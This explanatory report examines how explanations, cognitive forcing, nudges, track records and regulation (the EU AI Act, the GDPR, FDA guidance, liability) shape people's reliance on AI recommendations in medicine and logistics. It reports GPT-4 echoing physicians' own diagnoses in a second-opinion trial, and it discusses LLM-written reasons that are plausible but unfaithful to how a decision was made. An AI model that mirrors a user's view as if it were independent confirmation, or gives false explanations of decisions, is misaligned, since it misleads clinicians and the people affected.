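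Field studies of newer systems mostly measure a system's overall results without isolating the effect of explanations. Li, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, worked with a chain that introduced recommendations in only some of its stores. The recommendations improved service levels by 2.9% without additional stock and reduced the time managers spent on orders each day. These results are a good reason to use such a system, but the study compared stores with and without recommendations, so it can't show whether explanations would have helped managers choose which recommendations to follow.

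There seem to be almost no field experiments on explanations in warehousing and dispatch. The best evidence comes from stock planning, pricing and sales forecasting, where planners usually have hours or days to decide. A dispatcher with a driver waiting at the gate may have no time to read a list of inputs, let alone think about what it leaves out.

Much of what companies hear about reliance comes from vendors. Afresh, which sells ordering software for fresh food, says stores follow 94% of its recommendations on average, across more than 12,700 departments. It treats rising adherence as a sign that financial results will follow. However, The Packer's *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle*, which covers a report by the food-waste organisation ReFED, describes store managers who frequently override accurate recommendations. The article also mentions projected savings of $2.7 million a year,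 based on a pilot, at a grocer that tried Afresh.

Even if the 94% figure is correct, it is weak evidence that staff follow the right recommendations and reject the wrong ones. Suppose a department receives 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and follows 940. The staff may have rejected all 50 wrong ones and ten right ones, which would be excellent, or they may have rejected 60 right ones and followed all 50 wrong ones.

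## What else improves reliance besides an explanation?

Besides explaining recommendations, a hospital or company can influence which ones staff follow by changing when staff see them, having the AI respond to a person's own opinion, or showing how well the AI's past advice turned out. Some of these measures take a lot of time, and some change how often people follow the AI without helping them judge when they should.

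### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing interrupts a decision so that the person has to think about it, for example with a checklist or an enforced pause. It is based on the idea that people rarely examine each explanation and instead form a general opinion of the AI, which they apply to every case.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three kinds of forcing with 199 online workers. Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main ingredient and gave bad advice. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to click a button to see it, answer first, or wait 30 seconds. The three kinds of forcing worked about equally well. The share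 of answers that named the right ingredient to remove was:

| | No AI | AI without forcing | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced the share of answers that followed its advice from 64% to 48%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also followed good advice less often. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes this drawback.

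Reliance did become better calibrated, since people gave up much more bad advice than good. In signal-detection terms, *d′* rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5. But good advice was three times as common as bad, so a 5-point loss on good advice cancelled most of the 19-point gain on bad advice. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate AI, forcing would lower accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time. Forcing might still be worthwhile if following bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

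Cognitive forcing also takes time. Sökel's retailer has about 810 order lines a day, so a 30-second wait for each would add up to nearly seven hours a day. Reserving the wait for unusually large orders would make more sense.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the evidence for this is mixed. Participants found the cognitive forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. However, average liking and trust didn't differ significantly between the designs with and without forcing.

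The benefit may also depend on whether a person enjoys mental effort. Forcing significantly helped only people who do on the full task, which included choosing the replacement, but it helped both groups by similar amounts on the easier part, finding the ingredient to remove.

Results from medicine are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In Xu's dermatology experiments, making people answer before they saw the advice did not significantly change overall accuracy.

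### A traffic light for each answer

A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to decide. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested one with 72 physicians who had been trained to use AI. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

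One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light for the recommendation. The researchers averaged the ratings from three LLMs of different families. Physicians who received these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Training alone doesn't seem to protect physicians from errors in AI suggestions. NEJM Clinician describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received GPT-4o suggestions with planted errors still did significantly worse than those who received error-free ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

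Besides reminding physicians to be careful, the traffic light shows them assessments from three other LLMs, so they can tell which recommendations to doubt. A benchmark score can't do this because it is the same for every case. The physicians received the traffic light and the benchmark score together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

It is also unclear how well the traffic light would work on a ward. Other LLMs may easily spot an error a researcher planted in a good answer, but miss one ChatGPT makes itself if they would make the same error. The light would then be green for a wrong diagnosis, the same problem as a confident mistake on any other confidence display. Also, half the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so a warning had more chances to help than it would with a more accurate system.

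The average score may have risen because physicians rejected more bad advice, because they followed more good advice when the light was green, or both. Either would be an improvement, but a hospital worried about over-reliance needs to know which happened. A coloured light takes the physician much less time than writing down a diagnosis first.

### An AI that compares notes with the clinician

An LLM can also respond to the clinician's reasoning instead of just giving its own answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to do this and tested it with 70 US physicians on up to six written cases each.

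In the "second opinion" group, physicians wrote down their diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. GPT-4 gave its own analysis, then a table showing where the two analyses agreed and differed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. The physician could discuss these with GPT-4 before giving a final answer. In the "first opinion" group, physicians saw GPT-4's analysis before they formed their own, and the comparison was optional.

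Physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% with AI as a second opinion and 85% with AI as a first opinion. The overall scores of the two AI-assisted groups didn't differ significantly, but the first-opinion group did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, which wasn't significantly different from either group's score.

The 75% comes from the first answers of the second-opinion group, since there was no separate group without AI. Some of that group's improvement may have come from seeing the case again. The researchers attribute the gains to the collaborative design, because an earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from an ordinary LLM. But only 8% of the physicians in the new trial had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier one. Including a group that used ordinary GPT-4 in the same trial would have better tested the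 effect of the design.

With AI as a second opinion, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. GPT-4 was better at these cases than the physicians were, so we would expect a similar ratio even if they had adopted its suggestions fairly indiscriminately. The trial is evidence that physicians used the AI more effectively than in the earlier study, but it is weaker evidence that they learned to recognise its mistakes.

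In this comparison, GPT-4 was supposed to analyse each case independently, but it tended to repeat what the physician had written. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of second-opinion cases, compared with 3% of first-opinion cases. A physician could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation. One remedy would be to withhold the physician's answers from the LLM until it has finished its own analysis.

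Physicians averaged 10.5 minutes per case with AI first and 11.5 minutes with AI second, but the difference was not significant. At least 95% in each group said they would use the system in their daily work. However, they had volunteered for a study of AI, and a physician with a full waiting room may be less willing to spend that long on a discussion.

### Showing a track record

Another option is to show people how the AI's recommendations have turned out. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared this with explanations in two experiments, with 800 and 711 online participants. Participants estimated how likely couples were to want a second date after speed dating, then saw an AI's estimates and could revise their own. Some saw which factors influenced the AI's estimates, either in general or for that couple, and some learned after each answer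 what the couple had decided.

Learning the outcomes made people move further towards the AI's estimates, by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations had smaller effects that weren't consistent across the experiments. The paper calls this movement "behavioral trust", but it is a measure of reliance. Outcomes and explanations improved accuracy modestly at most, so the greater reliance brought little benefit.

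A short track record also doesn't reliably show how good an AI is. Suppose one AI is right 80% of the time and another 60%. Over ten cases, the better one has a 12% chance of being right six times or fewer, and the worse one has a 17% chance of being right at least eight times. A physician who gets one alert every few days would need months to tell the two apart.

A cumulative record smooths out some of this luck. In an experiment by Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, 609 online participants managed an imaginary bread shop. For 30 rounds, most of them chose between their own order and an AI's. They differed in what they learned about the AI:

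| Information about the AI | Recommendations followed | Trust afterwards (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| General information only | 45.2% | 4.09 |
| Why it makes its recommendations | 46.5% | 4.19 |
| How it calculates them | 39.9% | 3.93 |
| Both why and how | 35.7% | 4.33 |
| Its total earnings beside the participant's own | 48.2% | 4.84 |

Showing participants the AI's earnings clearly raised their trust, but they didn't follow its recommendations significantly more often than those given only general information. People who learned both why and how the AI worked followed it less. Altintas and colleagues think that understanding the calculation made participants believe they could do better, much like the allocators at Tapestry. Only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the AI.

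The participants had no information that the AI lacked, so they would usually have done better by following it more often. Even when they could see that it earned more than they did, they rejected about half of its recommendations. Altintas and colleagues recruited the earnings group four months after the others, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

When demand was less predictable, participants relied on the AI more but trusted it less. They followed 48.3% of its recommendations when daily demand varied between 50 and 950 loaves, and 37.5% when it varied between 450 and 550. Their trust was probably lower because even a good order often looked wrong the next day.

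Showing users an AI's failures as well as its successes may help more than showing only its successes. *Can Providing Algorithmic Performance Information Facilitate Humans' Inventory Ordering Behaviors?* reports two field experiments in which both positive and negative information about an algorithm's performance improved managers' orders. Negative information helped more, and its benefit was greatest for products with low sales and uncertain demand.

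This is the best sign that a track record can make reliance better calibrated, not just greater. Negative information is unlikely to work only by making managers more obedient, and the study found that managers both deliberated more and complied more. A record of an algorithm's failures, like a list of the inputs it uses, can help a manager decide when to depart from its advice. For example, a company could show a planner that recommendations for a product have been too high in six of the past eight weeks.

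Daschner and Obermaier point out in *Do We Use Relatively Bad (Algorithmic) Advice?* that research on getting people to use algorithms' advice has largely ignored the risk that the advice is bad.

### Different help for different tasks

The best kind of support may depend on what people can check. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, first gave 27 people visual puzzles in which they had to work out the missing panel in a pattern. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, which was either a heat map or reasons written by an LLM. They could change their answer each time:

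| | Accuracy | Decision confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| With an explanation as well | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The answer improved people's accuracy but not their confidence. The explanation only made them more confident, so a company that judged the two by asking its staff how sure they felt would have wrongly credited the explanation.

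In a second experiment, 100 people solved similar puzzles with different kinds of support. All the groups with AI did much better than the group without it, but adding explanations, heat maps or probabilities to the AI's answer did not significantly improve performance.

Explanations did much better with 80 people who answered verbal logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose questions so that ChatGPT-5 was right on 60% of them:

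| Support | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and LLM's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The LLM's explanations helped people follow right answers and correct wrong ones, which is what calibrated reliance requires. The group that saw them was also the only one to score higher than the AI's 60%. Even so, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

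The difference is probably because readers can check each step of a verbal argument against the text of the question. A description of a visual pattern is harder to check, and solving the puzzle again may take no more work. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Cohen's logic experiment had only 20 people in each group, so the exact figures could change a good deal in a larger test.

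Cohen and colleagues also calculated what would happen on the visual puzzles if software accepted the AI's answer whenever its probability was far above that of the next best option, and otherwise kept the person's answer. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5% in the group that saw probabilities. The calculation was done afterwards on the same participants' answers, so the rule still needs testing on new data. It would also take some decisions away from the person responsible for the result, which is a much bigger change in a hospital than in a puzzle.

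### What people learn from using a system

Experiments often last less than an hour, while clinicians may use a system for years. At St. Michael's Hospital, a larger share of the patients flagged by CHARTwatch got their extra vital-sign checks as time went on. Staff may have learned to rely on the alerts, or the protocol may just have become routine. The increase doesn't show whether staff became better at recognising false alerts.

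Experience should also help people notice when a system gets worse. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 final-year medical students and 30 physicians. Each participant judged whether 40 heartbeat recordings were normal, with help from an AI that had supposedly been 96% accurate in tests. The AI was correct on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

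Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did reject some of the bad advice, since always following an AI that is always wrong would have reduced their accuracy to zero. But only six of the 48 reported noticing that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

Half of the participants had to judge each recording before seeing the AI's answer. This clearly wasn't the safeguard the researchers had hoped for. Their first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, but from the second block onwards, the changes these participants made after seeing the AI's answer lowered their accuracy. In the last block, this half got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, that is only weak evidence that judging first made things worse.

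The participants also seem to have doubted themselves more readily than the AI. Their confidence in their first answers fell even though those answers were no less accurate than before. Their trust in the AI fell by only about a tenth between the first and last blocks. The high accuracy figure they saw at the start may have helped keep their trust high, so a track record needs to be kept up to date. A real malfunction might be less extreme than the one in the study, and physicians on a ward would have other information about the patient.

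Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers monitor systems centrally instead of relying on individual physicians to notice a fault. If a hospital compared 100 recent outputs with confirmed diagnoses, a drop from 90 correct to 60 would be obvious. A physician who had used the system for five of those patients would see, on average, only one or two more mistakes than before.

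## What do the law, courts and patients require?

Some rules require the developer of an AI system to inform the hospital that uses it, and a patient usually can't enforce these. Other rules require the hospital or company to inform the person affected by a decision.

### What a developer owes a hospital

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. It defines the provider as whoever develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer as the organisation that uses it. Its main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk.

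The European Commission's *Article 13*, the current text of the transparency rule, requires the provider's instructions to state the system's purpose, its accuracy and any known circumstances that could lower that accuracy. The instructions must also cover performance for specific groups of people "when appropriate", and the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output "where applicable".

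A provider whose system can't explain its outputs seems to have nothing to describe under that last heading. The system must still be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately, but a radiologist can interpret "87% probability of cancer" without knowing why the figure is 87%. The article doesn't mention calibration, so a provider might report only an AUROC.

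The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, also places duties mainly on the provider. The provider must enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. It must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. That seems right, since a provider can put a warning on the screen but can't give a nurse more time to look at the patient. Making users aware of the bias is also a modest goal, because even physicians trained in AI can be misled by its errors.

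Article 14 of the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face recognised in a crowd, before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for a diagnosis.

### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. According to Mondaq's *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge for AI*, this category covers most AI devices in class IIa or above, but not the simplest devices or those a hospital makes for its own use. A European hospital that built its own version of CHARTwatch would probably be exempt from these duties.

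A system can also be high-risk because of its purpose. The list in *Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes sorting emergency patients by urgency, dispatching ambulances, deciding who is eligible for public healthcare, and allocating work based on people's behaviour or personal traits. A triage program can be high-risk for both reasons, and the law firm Osborne Clarke notes that such a program has to meet both sets of obligations.

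The list does not include stock orders or ordinary delivery routes. It does include safety components for managing road traffic, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarifies that software meant only to improve performance or efficiency has no safety function. A program that shortens truck routes should therefore not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people.

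Logistics software can be high-risk when it determines who gets help. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the examples of a system that recommends where to send staff during a wildfire and one that local authorities use to distribute limited hours of home care. Software that only models how a wildfire might spread is outside the category.

Staff rosters are harder to classify. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reads the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 as presuming that shift-scheduling algorithms are high-risk. The wording of the list seems narrower. A roster that gives the busiest shifts to the fastest workers allocates work by personal traits, but it isn't obvious that a roster based only on expected demand and contracted hours does so.

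None of these systems has to meet the main duties yet. The Omnibus postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the purposes on the list and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other products. A system already on the market before the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers copies sold later. For example, the duties wouldn't apply to a triage program that a private hospital buys in 2029 if the provider sold the first copy in 2026 and hasn't significantly changed the design since. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

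### When the person affected can ask why

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask for an explanation of a decision based on a listed high-risk system if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they think harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

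Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, describes this as a duty of anyone who deploys a high-risk system. The text is narrower, because it covers only systems with a purpose on the list:

| System | High-risk? | Possible right to an explanation under Article 86? |
|---|---|---|
| Program that looks for tumours on X-rays | Yes, as a medical device | No |
| Program that ranks emergency patients by urgency | Yes, by purpose | Yes |
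| Program that distributes home-care hours | Yes, by purpose | Yes |
| Roster that assigns tasks by workers' past behaviour | Yes, by purpose | Yes |
| Stock allocation or truck routing | Normally no | No |

A patient whom software puts at the back of the queue may therefore have a claim to an explanation, while a patient whose cancer the X-ray program missed does not. This is strange, since the second patient may have suffered much more harm.

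It is also doubtful whether anybody can use the right yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) points out that the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and has applied since August 2026. But Chapter III contains the rules that define a high-risk system, so until December 2027 a deployer can argue that no system counts as high-risk.

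Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right. The research programme AlgoSoc expects this to limit its practical effect, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. That right concerns decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but in medicine a clinician normally makes the final decision. Ankolekar calls this a paradox because the human oversight meant to protect patients can also weaken their claim to an explanation.

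In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. A patient could try the same argument against a clinic that nearly always follows its software's recommendations.

In February 2025, the Court explained in case C-203/22 what "meaningful" requires. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, could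 be enough. If the company claims that the answer would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

Couriers and drivers who work through apps have a clearer right to an explanation than patients do. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, they can ask the platform to explain any decision that its automated system took or supported. Including supported decisions closes the gap in the GDPR, because a platform can't avoid giving an explanation by having a manager click "confirm". If the platform suspends an account or refuses payment, it also has to give written reasons. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so what a courier can claim now depends on the country.

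### An explanation that spares the developer regulation

In the United States, letting clinicians see the basis for a recommendation can help keep software from being classed as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, on a 2016 law that excludes some decision support software from the definition of a device. One condition, as quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, is that the software be intended to let a professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations" and not rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for the exclusion, no matter how clearly it shows the basis for its recommendations.

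The FDA recommends that, to meet the condition, the software or its label identify the software's intended use, intended patients and required inputs. According to Frier Levitt, another law firm, the software or label should also describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm.

These are mostly reasons to trust the system in general, and they don't show why one patient got a particular recommendation. A physician could read all of them and still not know that a network had relied on the word "portable" in an X-ray.

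The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and again on 29 January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the later version. The FDA now does not enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Previously the software had to offer a list. The change may be an improvement, since a ranked list of diagnoses did badly with Spitzer's radiologists, though that was only one experiment.

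Software for time-critical decisions may also now fail the FDA's test because the clinician has no time to review its basis, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). National Law Review adds that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is. The time-critical rule is sensible, because an explanation doesn't help much if the clinician can't read it before acting. But Covington notes that the FDA still hasn't said which decisions count as time-critical. Deciding how to respond to an alert that a patient may deteriorate within hours could well be one.

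The test doesn't give clinicians a right to an explanation. If the software fails it, the developer must follow medical device rules, but can still sell a system that explains nothing if the FDA finds it safe and effective. The guidance also covers only tools for health professionals, so it offers no equivalent for patients who consult an AI system directly.

Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required developers of certified electronic health record systems to give users access to a standard set of facts about the predictive tools they supply, including the training data and validation results. In December 2025, the health department proposed dropping this requirement as part of a wider cut in regulation. A hospital that depends on this information would do well to require the same disclosures in its contracts.

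### What would a jury think?

In a negligence case, a court typically asks whether the clinician acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have. Neither following the AI's recommendation nor having a policy of ignoring it settles that question. A physician who gives an unusual dose on the AI's advice still has to show that the dose was reasonable, and one who rejects the AI's advice to give the standard dose needs a reason for departing from standard care.

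Ordinary people seem to see it much the same way. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 US adults read about a physician who accepted or rejected an AI's advice and whose patient was then harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting the advice. Rejecting a recommendation for unusual care gave the physician no similar protection.

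A later experiment is closer to a real lawsuit. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to imagine that they were jurors. Each read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The share who sided with the patient was:

| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
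| Radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and jurors learned how often its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist got no significant protection if the AI had made the same mistake, but looked much worse if the AI had found the problem. Information about false alarms cancelled this effect for the brain bleed but made no significant difference for the cancer.

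The last row suggests that figures on a system's reliability can help defend a decision as well as inform it. A juror who hears that the AI flagged the bleed may assume that the radiologist ignored an obvious warning. If most such warnings are false, rejecting one looks much more reasonable. A hospital can't offer this defence if it never measured how many of the AI's warnings were false.

These participants read a short description and didn't hear expert witnesses or deliberate, so the percentages can't predict verdicts. The patient was ill in every version, so the AI was right whenever it disagreed with the radiologist. The experiment therefore can't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm and ordered a harmful biopsy. If radiologists expect legal trouble only for rejecting alarms, they may start to over-rely on the AI and accept too many.

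Patients in Europe will also find it easier to sue the developer. A new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers harm to individuals, so a retailer that loses sales because of a bad forecast can't use it.

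### What patients want their physician to do

Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, tested how patients might react to different uses of AI. In the first of two experiments, 489 people in Germany imagined four visits to an eye doctor, from a routine screening to an emergency. For some, the doctor used no AI. For others, the AI highlighted features in images of the retina, or highlighted them and also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor always made the final decision. Participants gave these average ratings out of 7:

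| | AI highlights features | AI also suggests a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the decision | 5.37 | 5.00 |
| Trustworthiness of the provider | 5.40 | 4.93 |
| Feeling that the decision neglects what is unique about them | 2.93 | 3.24 |
| Willingness to follow the advice | 5.62 | 5.42 |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant, but they were fairly small, and people were about as willing to follow the advice in both cases.

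The second experiment, with 570 people, also varied when the doctor saw the AI's output. A suggested diagnosis lowered trust when the doctor looked at it together with the images, but not when the doctor had examined the images first. In their written answers, participants worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor.

That worry is reasonable, but judging first may help less than patients expect, since it didn't clearly improve accuracy in Xu's or Schlicker's experiments. A hospital that adopts this order to reassure patients should still check whether it improves diagnoses. The participants were imagining a visit rather than waiting for their own results, and those in the first experiment were employees studying part-time, who may be more comfortable with technology than most eye patients. The stories didn't mention whether the AI and the doctor agreed, which a real patient would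 probably want to know.

Ankolekar suggests that a useful explanation for patients could cover the system's recommendation, its confidence level and what that means in practice, the cases where the system is known to perform badly, and the alternatives. A hospital could test the explanation by asking patients about these points after the consultation. This standard is harder to meet than handing over a document, because between 22% and 58% of people in the EU report difficulty with the health information they need. But it doesn't require physicians to explain the model's calculations, which many couldn't do.

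### Who can ask about a stock order?

If a store receives 40 cases instead of the 60 it ordered, its manager normally has no legal right to know why. The planner has to explain decisions only to people inside the company and to outsiders with a contract. A customer whose delivery was late may be entitled to know why if the contract sets a delivery time. An auditor may ask how a sales forecast supports the value of unsold stock in the accounts.

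In logistics, customers, auditors and managers often need different reasons from the ones a patient needs. The customer wants to know whether the supplier broke its promise, and the auditor wants to know whether the company applied the same method as last year. A contrastive explanation such as "moving load B would have cost 30 more" may satisfy the planner's manager but not the customer, who never agreed to wait so that the supplier could save 30.

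Because the law requires so little, companies can decide what to record and explain. That suits a business with hundreds of order lines a day, most of which nobody will question. But the same software may later start to affect people directly. A routing program that also assigns the well-paid jobs to couriers may bring the platform under the Platform Work Directive, and a company that never recorded why the program gave a job to one courier over another will find it hard to comply.

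### Does the explanation have to be faithful?

The rules differ on whether an explanation must be faithful to how the system reached its recommendation, and most aren't explicit. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider's instructions to be correct, but they describe the system in general. Article 86 requires "clear and meaningful" explanations, but a convincing false account could also fit that description. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the consumer organisation BEUC, insists that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. If so, it has to be faithful, because people can't effectively challenge a decision by disputing a reason that played no part in it.

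The Court of Justice comes closest to requiring faithfulness, since the customer must learn what was "actually applied" to her data. A company that asked an LLM to write a plausible reason for a refusal, without checking what had determined the refusal, would probably not meet this standard. The ruling concerns credit scores and the GDPR, but judges may well use it to interpret "meaningful" in Article 86.

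An explanation under Article 86 must also describe the system's role in the decision, which means it has to be accurate about what people did. If a hospital writes "a nurse reviewed the result" when the nurse only clicked "accept", its account is false even if everything it says about the model is true. Ankolekar makes a similar point, that physicians who have deferred to an algorithm may present its conclusion as their own judgement when they explain a decision.

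An unfaithful explanation is unlikely to be caught, because the patient can't inspect the model, the physician usually can't either, and a false reason may be easier to understand than the true one. An advantage of the counterfactual that the Court suggested is that a hospital can test it on the program before replying to the patient.
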